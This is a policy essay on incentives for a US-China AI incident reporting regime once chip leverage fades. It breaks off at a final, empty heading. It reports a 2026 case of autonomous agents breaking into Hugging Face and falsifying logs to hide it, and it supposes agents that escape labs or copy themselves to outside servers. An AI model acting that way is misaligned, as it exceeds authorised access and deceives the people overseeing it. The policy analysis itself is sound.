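# Keeping countries in an AI incident reporting regime once chip leverage runs out: market access, joint safety research and other incentives

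## What an AI incident reporting regime is, and what exists at the end of 2026

An AI incident reporting regime is a set of agreed rules under which countries tell one another when an AI system has gone seriously wrong, and later share what they learn about the cause. Aviation and public health have had similar international arrangements for decades. The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, have no such regime for AI. In September 2026 they agreed on a more limited measure, a direct line for warning each other about AI incidents.

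A government that reports an AI incident has to admit to a rival that one of its own companies lost control of something, and it may have to hand over technical details that the company would rather keep private. People who want a reporting regime therefore look for something to offer governments in return. For the United States, the obvious offer has been advanced AI chips, which American officials can license or refuse, but that bargaining power is weakening.

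An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm, or escapes its authorised limits. An event that nearly causes serious harm is a *near miss*. Suppose an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) gets into a hospital's network and staff shut it down before it breaks anything. The lesson is the same as if it had caused harm, but the event is easy to hide because there is no victim to complain.

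An *incident channel* is a direct line between two governments for notices of such events. It can exist without a duty to use it. A *reporting regime* adds that duty, with rules on what countries must report, how soon, to whom, and what they owe each other afterwards. Joining a regime doesn't guarantee honest reporting, since a country can sign, send delegates to every meeting, and still withhold its most embarrassing incident.

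Experts disagree about how severe an event must be to count as an AI incident. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, limit the term to discrete events that endanger life or property and call for an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, include any event in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes injury, disruption to critical infrastructure, property loss or an infringement of rights. Only this wider definition covers a hiring tool that discriminates. The narrower one covers near misses better because it requires only danger, while Zeng and colleagues require an actual consequence.

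### How one report would travel

A case from July 2026 illustrates the steps. According to a Reuters report relayed by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. The agents tried to hide what they were doing by falsifying logs.

An incident can't be reported until someone notices it. Normally that is the developer, who holds the logs, but here the developer was slow. OpenAI's own *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage date the attack to 11–13 July and OpenAI's discovery that its agents were probably responsible to 20 July. Hugging Face, the victim, had publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before that discovery.

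The developer then tells its government, either because a law obliges it to or because it judges that silence would look worse later.

Next, officials decide whether to tell the other country. Before this step, a government may not know about the incident. Now it knows and can withhold the news, so honest reporting depends on this decision. The decision also requires a threshold, and the experts VOA interviewed drew it in different places. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on events that gravely harm people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that disables a hospital. An agent that gained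 unauthorised access to a Chinese server and did little damage would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, added that anything involving nuclear command and control should reach both leaders quickly.

If the answer is yes, a notice goes out. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, an undated and unsigned policy memo, gives a sensible list of what the notice should contain: the model card (a short document describing the model), the nature of the failure, whether the developer has contained it, its impact, and the follow-up measures.

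The next step is follow-up, when the receiving government will want to know whether the failure is still spreading, whether models on its own soil share the flaw, and whether the other side did it on purpose. Much of the value of reporting comes from the last step, when both countries compare incidents, spot patterns, and pass the lessons to developers who have not yet had the same accident. A channel covers only the notice, so the steps before and after it need rules, or at least habits.

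### What the proposals ask for

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, also for IAPS, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body called AIRID. It would write shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, establish notification procedures, and hold consultations and reviews after an incident. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, a structure adapted from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement between the two countries' armed forces. Of the proposals here, AIRID comes closest to a full regime because it covers learning from incidents as well as warning of them, but it also leaves the most for the two governments to negotiate.

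Karson and Koh propose a lighter arrangement, a voluntary, communication-only line run by civilian agencies. In one arrangement they describe, the State Department would lead on the American side, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with AI developers. Its counterpart would be the Chinese Foreign Ministry, working with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the lead AI regulator. The two governments would use the line to share technical facts about shared dangers such as malfunctions, loss of control, misuse by non-state actors and theft by third parties. They would handle clearly hostile acts by states and disputes over blame through other channels. Karson and Koh prefer the word "notification" to "reporting" because "reporting" suggests regulation.

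The unsigned memo is more specific. It proposes that governments report within 48 hours any AI failure that leads to death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or a serious breach or disruption of critical infrastructure for over an hour. Reporting would be voluntary, confidential and non-punitive, on the grounds that mistrustful governments are unlikely to accept anything else. A working group of developers from both countries would review the reports.

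*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, recommends that companies report serious incidents within about 72 hours. It does not set a deadline for governments to notify each other.

| Proposal | Who tells whom | What counts | Deadline | Confidentiality and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godek and Elmgren | Governments, through a standing dialogue | The two sides would write a shared definition | The two sides would write notification procedures | No rule among the four functions |
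| Karson and Koh | Government to government | Urgent technical incidents; no state-attributed attacks | No fixed number of hours | Voluntary, with no enforceable commitments |
| *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* | Government to government | Harm to more than one person, losses over $200,000, or infrastructure down for over an hour | 48 hours from the incident | Voluntary, confidential, non-punitive |
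| GCSP | Companies, under common standards | Stolen model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks, failed biological safeguards, deception, loss of control | About 72 hours | Companies must not conceal; no rule for governments |

The memo's numbers look impractical. Its $200,000 threshold would cover many ordinary frauds and software failures, and all three of its triggers require harm that has already happened, which excludes near misses. The 48-hour deadline is a bigger problem because it runs from the incident. In the Hugging Face case, it would have passed days before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. A workable deadline would have to run from when the developer or the government finds out, but that creates an incentive to find out late.

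The memo would also send reports through existing secure points of contact, but Karson and Koh give good reasons to doubt that these are reliable. The Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, which would use up the memo's whole window. Chinese officials did not answer calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline after the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade or the 2001 air collision near Hainan. They also left the Defense Telephone Link unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon incident of 2023. A misread AI failure would do the most damage at times like these, when relations are at their worst.

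### What the two governments have agreed

After Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman announced that the U.S. and Chinese leaders had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, but he mentioned no signed text (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

The U.S.-China incident channel came out of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September, and each government published its own account. The White House fact sheet of 25 September, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes a newly established "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, a next exchange "by November 2026", and an agreement to establish "a bilateral communication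 channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text of 26 September, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), describes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", a next exchange "in November 2026" and a channel "for AI incidents". It lists them together as the seventh of eight items.

The two names probably refer to the same thing. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and he has said that all US documents will use it. Still, neither government has published a definition, and a government that wanted to avoid reporting a failure in a fairly ordinary system could argue that the system was not "super". More importantly, both passages commit the two countries to set up a channel but include no commitments about using it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was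 unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had pressed for the channel in the talks before the summit, described it as a direct channel for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents. He also said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the purpose was partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either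 government should do after an alert. China's public summary did not include Bessent's items on testing and human control.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The readout mentions neither the channel nor the Dialogue. Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day in Washington, he announced that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails". He did not say what these would be, when negotiators would work them out or how they would apply, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting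 with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported. Bessent said the same day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That commitment concerns how AI is used and does not oblige anyone to report a failure.

The November exchange took place if the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen counts, since they discussed AI there and The Korea Times had read the September wording as pointing to that meeting. If it required a meeting of officials under the Dialogue's name, neither the Chinese readout nor the press coverage of the trip up to 21 November describes one. Nor does the coverage mention either government naming a contact point, testing the hotline or sending a notice. The hotline may be working without publicity,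 but the public evidence shows only a promise to have one. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested after the September summit that its limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

### What a government can know

Even with a working channel, a government can share only what it has learned. Triolo told VOA that both governments would need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for telling each other. Such rules are only partly in place.

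The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. In the United States, reporting duties come from state law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control only when either results in death or bodily injury. Developers normally have 15 days to report to a state emergency office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline but takes effect only on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). At the federal level, GCSP reported in July that Congress was still debating reporting rules, and Trump's executive order of June relies on voluntary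 cooperation from developers.

A Californian company could therefore obey state law by reporting on day 15, after a 48-hour or 72-hour window had closed. SB 53 might not require a company to report an event like the Hugging Face break-in, in which no one died.

According to GCSP, China's frameworks require rapid reporting of serious incidents. Karson and Koh point out that China's 2025 National Emergency Response Plan places AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, but they judge the domestic reporting infrastructure in both countries to be underdeveloped. Zeng and colleagues assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

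Better domestic law would help governments learn more about incidents, but it would not make them share what they learn. Karson and Koh hope that both governments will be about equally afraid, because if both believe the channel protects them, neither has reason to demand concessions for joining. If that fear turns out to be too weak or too uneven, countries will need another reason to stay in a reporting regime and disclose incidents they could have hidden. The usual American incentive, access to chips, is becoming less effective. A new US rule restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and a country that already expects to go without those chips loses little by staying silent.

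## Whether countries need outside incentives to report

Some writers on US–China relations think governments need no reward for warning each other about AI incidents, because doing so is already in their interest. Charlie Andrade, a student at the University of Kansas, makes this argument in *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026), a runner-up in an essay contest.

Andrade starts with the failure of American tariffs and export controls against China. Drawing on the political scientist William Norris, Andrade argues that economic pressure works when the target needs the goods more than the sender does, can't buy them elsewhere, and is able to concede what the sender demands. The trade war met none of these conditions. China could retaliate, for example by restricting exports of rare earth minerals, since it controls roughly 70% of the world's supply. Andrade thinks this balance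 is helpful when it comes to AI accidents. Neither government gains from a catastrophic AI failure on the other's soil, so "mutual vulnerability makes a notification channel self-enforcing", and each side only has to give one official the authority to run it.

A country can have a strong reason to report even without outside incentives. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a Chinese laboratory and starts attacking American hospital networks. If Beijing stays silent, Washington may conclude that the Chinese state is behind the attack and retaliate. A phone call would cause Beijing some embarrassment but could prevent a much worse outcome. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* rests partly on the same worry, that one government will mistake a small AI failure for a deliberate act.

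In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also see no need for bargaining. They want officials to exchange testing methods and safeguards in "parallel", with neither side's actions depending on a concession from the other. Their model is the 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each leader thought the policy sensible for his own country, so the two sides had to negotiate only when and how to announce it. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the two governments might also commit to contacting each other between meetings if something urgent happens.

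Both proposals are more plausible because they are narrow. Andrade's channel is for incidents involving AI in military command systems, where a misunderstanding could start a war. MacCarthy and Schonander mostly want governments to share good practice, which is much easier than admitting a failure. Neither shows that a government would report an embarrassing accident that nobody else had noticed.

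### Who pays for a report

In a variant of the example, the Chinese laboratory's agent copies itself to an outside server, staff find and delete the copy within an hour, and nobody in the United States knows about it. The laboratory has already learned what it needs to fix its own system. A report would help American developers avoid the same mistake, but it would also expose a weakness in Chinese security, might reveal how the agent worked, and would give critics of China something to quote. China would therefore get little of the benefit from reporting despite bearing nearly all the harm.

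Countries have the most reason of their own to report an incident when the danger is crossing a border or other countries are about to find out anyway. They have the least reason to report near misses contained at home, even though these are the incidents they can learn from with the least harm.

A government that receives no reports can't easily tell whether its rival has had no accidents or has hidden them, so it doesn't know when to retaliate. This weakens the argument that self-interest will lead countries to report today in order to receive reports tomorrow, because that kind of exchange works if each side can see whether the other is reporting its accidents.

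Public databases of AI incidents give some idea of what voluntary reporting produces. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined two of them, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, which held 657 and 905 incidents in May 2024. Anyone could submit an incident to either, but neither offered an incentive to do so. Four named contributors had submitted about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, and its most common sources were newspapers and news sites such as *The Guardian* and *The Verge*. Agarwal and Nene warn that incidents may go unreported without legal duties or rewards. Because the databases mostly collected what journalists had already found, they are weak evidence of how governments would use a confidential channel. They do suggest that letting anyone submit reports isn't enough to reveal incidents that developers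 would rather keep private.

Governments decide separately whether to join a regime, whether to stay in it, and whether to disclose an incident they could hide. Joining is public and fairly easy, and a government may do it for prestige or to have a say in the rules. Staying is also public, but a government has to keep choosing it as relations with other members change, so it needs a continuing benefit that it would lose by leaving. When a government decides whether to disclose an incident it could hide, the other members don't see the choice. A reward for joining or staying goes equally to members that report honestly and members that don't. To affect disclosure, an incentive has to leave a country better off reporting than hiding, and its strength depends on the chance that others will discover the truth.

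### A treaty that nearly everyone joined

Nuclear accident reporting is probably the closest precedent among rival states. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union made no public announcement until Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September, and it took effect on 27 October. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, of which four are international organisations and 132 are countries, including China, Russia and the United States.

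The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a country that has a qualifying accident to "forthwith" tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and any countries that may be physically affected what happened, when and where. The country must then promptly share what it knows about the cause and the radioactive release, and may do so in confidence. Each member must also keep a contact point available at all times.

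The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (2022) sets no penalty for failing to report an accident. A dispute can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a country can opt out of both, as Egypt did. Any member may leave with a year's notice. According to the same document, the nuclear-weapon states also said they were ready to voluntarily notify other countries of accidents outside the Convention's scope that might have radiological effects across borders.

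All this supports Andrade, at least on whether countries will join and stay. Rival governments signed up without anyone offering them trade or technology in return, and the Convention has lasted forty years.

In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations in at least fourteen European countries detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fission that doesn't normally occur in air. The IAEA asked 43 member states in the region about it, and none reported an event that could explain it. Simulations traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak plant reprocesses spent nuclear fuel. Rosatom, the state company that owns Mayak, denied that any of its sites had had an incident. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA said it could not determine the location of the release "without factual reporting from a State of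 the origin".

Scientists then worked out most of what happened from an air filter in Vienna. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, measured the proportions of ruthenium's stable forms on the filter. These proportions depend on the type of reactor and how long the fuel spent in it, so they can distinguish civilian fuel from fuel used to make plutonium for weapons. The ruthenium matched spent civilian fuel from a Russian-designed reactor. Earlier work had put the release at about 250 terabecquerels (250 trillion radioactive decays per second). Hopp and colleagues concluded that it most likely came from Mayak and was probably the largest accidental release from civilian reprocessing. Their paper appeared in June 2020, more than two and a half years after the release.

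Russian authorities may have known about the accident and said nothing, or the plant's managers may have hidden it from them. A Russian nuclear institute set up an international commission to investigate, but ENSREG, the European group of nuclear regulators, regretted that the commission could not reach a joint conclusion.

It is also possible that nobody broke the Convention. ASN, the French nuclear regulator, wrote in *Detection of traces of ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France* that the Convention required notification. But ASN found that the ruthenium levels in France and other European countries had no consequences for health, and the duty covers only releases that could be of "radiological safety significance for another State". A government that wanted to stay silent could say that its accident fell below this threshold. An AI regime that required reports only of incidents dangerous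 to other countries would have the same weakness, because the country with the most reason to hide an incident would be the first to judge how dangerous it was.

One case doesn't tell us how often countries conceal nuclear accidents, but it does show that a country can stay silent about one even when membership is nearly universal. AI incidents may also be harder to detect from outside. Radioactive material leaves traces that a neighbouring country can collect and analyse, while an AI failure contained inside a company's own computers may leave nothing for outsiders to find.

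### What happens to those who report

American aviation has had more success in getting people to report events they could easily hide. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others about mistakes and near misses. A pilot who briefly strays into the wrong airspace may be the only person who knows about it, and may have broken a rule. Admitting it to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces the rules, could mean a fine or a suspended licence.

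The FAA first tried to run the system itself, setting up a programme in April 1975, months after a TWA crash in Virginia killed 92 people. Most aviation organisations opposed it, according to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980). Some of their members believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data from an earlier, supposedly cooperative study of near collisions. The FAA then brought in NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, as an "honest broker". The NASA-run system started in April 1976, with a promise of anonymity and limited immunity.

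Anyone who files a report today sends it to NASA. NASA returns a stamped strip with the reporter's name as proof of filing, keeps no copy of it, and removes identifying details before passing on the lessons. The FAA promises not to seek the reports or use them for enforcement. It can still learn of a violation some other way, and then the receipt becomes valuable. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may record a finding of violation but will impose no fine or suspension if the person:

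- broke the rule inadvertently;
- was not involved in a crime, an accident, or conduct showing a lack of competence;
- has had no FAA finding of violation in the previous five years;
- reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

Promising immunity to pilots who report is a clever outside incentive. Pilots give up very little by reporting, and they risk the normal penalty if they stay silent and the FAA finds out. The incentive needs both the immunity and the threat of a penalty, because immunity is worth nothing to someone who expects no punishment.

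Eisenbraun reports that the FAA, the aviation community and the system's managers all originally considered immunity "an absolutely critical incentive". At first, a single timely report protected everyone involved in an event. In 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, proposed ending this "blanket immunity", as he called it, because the agency thought it interfered with enforcement. Pilots' and business aviation groups objected strongly, and Bond settled for a compromise. An evaluation in June 1979 found that aviation groups saw significant safety benefits, while the FAA's responses were largely negative. It's hard to say how much of the reporting came from immunity and how much from trust in NASA.

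Unlike pilots, countries can't report anonymously when only two of them share a channel, and no authority above them would fine them if they didn't report. Members of an AI regime would have to agree among themselves how to protect countries that report incidents and what those that conceal them would lose.

Without that protection, South Africa faced travel bans after it reported a new variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. It told the World Health Organization (WHO) about the variant on 24 November 2021, and its scientists announced the finding publicly the next day. WHO named the variant Omicron on 26 November. Britain had already announced a ban on flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours, which began that day. The United States barred most travellers from eight southern African countries from 29 November until the end of December. Dutch health authorities then found Omicron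 in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so the variant had been in Europe before South Africa reported it, but the American ban still covered only southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its ability to detect new variants quickly.

The governments that imposed the bans said they were protecting their populations, and many of their officials surely meant it. But their motives hardly matter to a health minister deciding whether to announce the next variant. After reporting the variant, South Africa lost tourists and flights at the start of its summer season, while a country that hadn't looked for it lost nothing. This doesn't prove that any government later hid a variant, and South Africa reported promptly. But South Africa had an open scientific community that would have been hard to silence, and a government with tighter control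 over its AI laboratories would find it much easier to keep an incident quiet.

An AI regime should therefore penalize countries for concealing incidents, and never for the incidents they report. Aviation comes close to this rule, but its protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. An AI reporting regime only needs to stop other members from treating the report itself as an offence. It needn't shield companies from claims by people they have harmed.

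Market access is a difficult incentive to use because a government that learns of a dangerous flaw in a foreign AI product may have to suspend its sale, which would feel like a penalty to the country that reported the flaw. Governments could reduce this problem by suspending every product with the same flaw, whoever disclosed it, and lifting the suspension once the developer has fixed it. A developer that hid the flaw could face a longer exclusion, but members would have to prove the concealment, and the ruthenium case suggests that this can take years even with good physical evidence.

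### A channel cut off over Taiwan

Members can also lose a channel for reasons unrelated to reporting. China and the United States signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998, after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996. Under it, their officers meet to discuss safety between their forces at sea and in the air. South China Morning Post's *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi's Taiwan trip* describes such contacts as stabilising military relations and sometimes the wider relationship.

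Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. On 5 August, China's foreign ministry listed eight responses in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). It said it was "canceling" the maritime meetings and two other sets of military talks, and "suspending" cooperation on illegal migration, criminal cases, transnational crime, drugs and climate change. Although China had canceled the maritime meetings rather than suspended them, they resumed in April 2024, after Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restore military contacts.

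Nothing in the maritime talks had provoked this. Perry World House's *The Legacy of the Nancy Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* notes that the eight measures were in fields important to the Biden administration. Beijing seems to have targeted these forms of cooperation because Washington valued them, so a channel can be at risk because it is useful.

This is a serious problem for Andrade's argument. Both countries were vulnerable to a collision at sea, and the risk was higher than usual in the weeks around Pelosi's visit, but Beijing still stopped the meetings meant to reduce it. Godek and Elmgren, who take the maritime agreement as a model for their AI dialogue, argue that the two countries can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see value in them. Most of the agreement's history supports this, including the later resumption of the meetings, but the talks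 stopped during the months when they were most needed.

Tying reporting to market access or chips would give each side more reasons to interrupt it. If Washington makes trade benefits depend on China's reports, Beijing can stop reporting in protest at a tariff, and Washington may be tempted to find fault with the reports to win a concession on something else. Even without a formal link, other disputes can enter the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander recall that the first US–China meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, turned to political and trade complaints after the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. They would keep export controls out of the dialogue.

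Their advice would protect the channel but leave countries with little reason to disclose what they could hide. A sensible compromise may be two separate arrangements. An emergency channel would carry urgent warnings, and no country could lose the right to send or receive them, whatever else it had done. A reporting regime would cover follow-up, near misses and shared lessons, and only countries that kept its rules would get its benefits.

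The emergency channel should be unconditional because a country that cut it off to punish another would also hurt itself. If an American AI agent is loose in Chinese networks, the United States wants Beijing to know that the attack is an accident, even if China has broken every reporting rule it agreed to.

Even if emergency warnings are free, countries that want detailed findings would still have to join the conditional regime, because a warning can leave out most of what a developer could learn from. The government sending it only has to tell the other government what is happening, whether it is under control and that it wasn't deliberate. Some countries might still take the free warnings and ignore the rest.

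A stronger objection is that the maritime agreement had no condition about Taiwan either, and Beijing cancelled the meetings anyway. A government that promises never to use the emergency channel as leverage can't make the other do the same. Keeping the channel small and technical, with no summit announcements or trade benefits attached, would at least make cutting it a weaker political signal.

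## How access to chips works as leverage, and how it runs out

Advanced AI chips give the United States and a few allies leverage because hardly anyone else can make them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors that developers use to train and run large AI models. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, which do the computing inside these processors. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies the processors with data at high speed. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. These details are from the notes to a draft treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book warning that superintelligent AI would lead to human extinction.

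The supply of AI chips is much more concentrated than the nuclear trade. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each sensitive item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three companies. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so five friendly governments can control the supply if they agree.

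Withholding finished chips reduces the computing power a country can add this year, while withholding the machines that make chips affects whether it will ever be able to supply itself, and so how long the leverage lasts. The United States has controlled exports of both since October 2022, but China can still buy many of the machines. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, argued for tighter controls in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, complaining that China buys enormous volumes of chipmaking equipment from Japanese and Dutch suppliers, and from American firms that ship from offshore.

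### Selling chips only to members

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would use export controls to make access to chips a benefit of membership. It is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that don't comply with the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards. A new international AI agency would write safety rules and check whether countries followed them. Members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries the agency had found compliant, and a country that lost access could get it back by complying again.

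Belfield thinks the threat of losing access to chips would keep working because countries can't usefully stockpile them. New generations arrive so quickly that a company cut off today falls behind within a few years, or even months. Before using chips as leverage, members would develop ways to track them, starting with a registry that gives each chip a unique number, then adding random audits, and then hardware features that confirm a chip's location or shut it down unless it keeps receiving permission to run.

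*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a more drastic proposal: the United States and China would lead a coalition to ban the training of AI models above a set size. The coalition would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure to encourage them to join, and would use economic sanctions where that wasn't enough. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website similarly lets members sell chips and chipmaking equipment to each other but not to outsiders. Members' chip purchases would normally be approved, but approval for equipment wouldn't be presumed, because a country could join, build its own chip industry and then withdraw.

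Neither proposal was designed for incident reporting. Both reward conduct that inspectors can check, such as where chips are kept or how large a training run is. An offer of chips could therefore persuade a country to join a reporting regime, and perhaps to pass a domestic reporting law, but it could not by itself persuade the country to disclose an incident it could hide.

Neither proposal relies on chips to bring China in. Scher and colleagues make China a founding leader, so the rewards are meant for other countries. Belfield leaves China a way to join but expects the agency to consist of American allies, partly because China objects to the chip controls themselves.

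Belfield also concedes that a members-only rule gives outsiders a reason to smuggle chips and to build their own. In 2024 he judged the smuggling "relatively small and insignificant", but that judgement is now out of date. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022.) Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power at the time.

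### Selling chips and renting them

A seller loses some leverage with each chip it sells, because the buyer can keep using the chip for several years regardless of how relations change. The seller can then only refuse further sales, which matters a good deal when each generation of chips is much better than the last, but very little if the buyer already has enough.

A renter uses chips in someone else's data centre over the internet, and the owner can end the arrangement. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* says that Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in early November 2026, after American officials expressed concerns. If Tencent had bought the chips and installed them in China, American officials could not have switched them off. Renting chips to a country is therefore a better way to reward continued good behaviour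 than selling them, although a customer keeps any model it finished training before the lease ended.

For years the US had no rule in force against such rentals. Feith says the Biden administration issued one in its last days and the Trump administration undid it. The House has twice passed a Remote Access Security Act, but the first version stalled in the Senate. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes resistance to the bill from industry groups and from foreign governments wary of such broad US authority over a cross-border service.

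How much this matters depends on how much of China's computing power is rented, and estimates range from a fifth to over a third. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* cites the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, for both the rented and the smuggled share. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report relaying the South China Morning Post, gives IFP's figure for the total. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports another estimate, from the analyst Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, an independent Chinese advisory firm. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, has made two estimates, the earlier one drawing on its *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

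| Estimate | China's total, in H100-equivalents | Rented abroad | Smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | About 2 million (implied) | – | About a third |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2.8 million (range 1.8–4.8 million) | Over a third | – |
| IFP, before the November 2026 rule | 4.6 million | 24% | 22% |
| Hutong Research, November 2026 | – | About 30% | – |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | At least 6 million (implied) | About a fifth | – |

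The estimates differ mostly on total capacity. IFP puts rented capacity at about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. ChinaTalk's April figures imply slightly under a million or more, and its November figure is roughly 1.2 million for the large clusters suited to training the most advanced models. About a million chips would be a third of the total on low estimates and a fifth on high ones. ChinaTalk also calculates that rented clusters make up a third of the computing power China can use for that advanced training, which is a better guide to what Chinese developers would lose. Hutong gives no total for its 30% figure, so it's impossible to tell whether it fits the same pattern.

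The smuggling figures can also be loosely reconciled. IFP's 22% works out to about a million H100-equivalents, so the smuggled stock may have grown during 2026 but more slowly than China's total, which would explain its smaller share. But Epoch AI's range is so wide that almost any later figure would fit within it.

The difference between rented and smuggled chips matters more for leverage than the exact share of each. Washington can cut off access to rented chips if it enforces its rules. It can try to stop further smuggling, but it can't cut off the chips already in China.

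### How chip leverage ends

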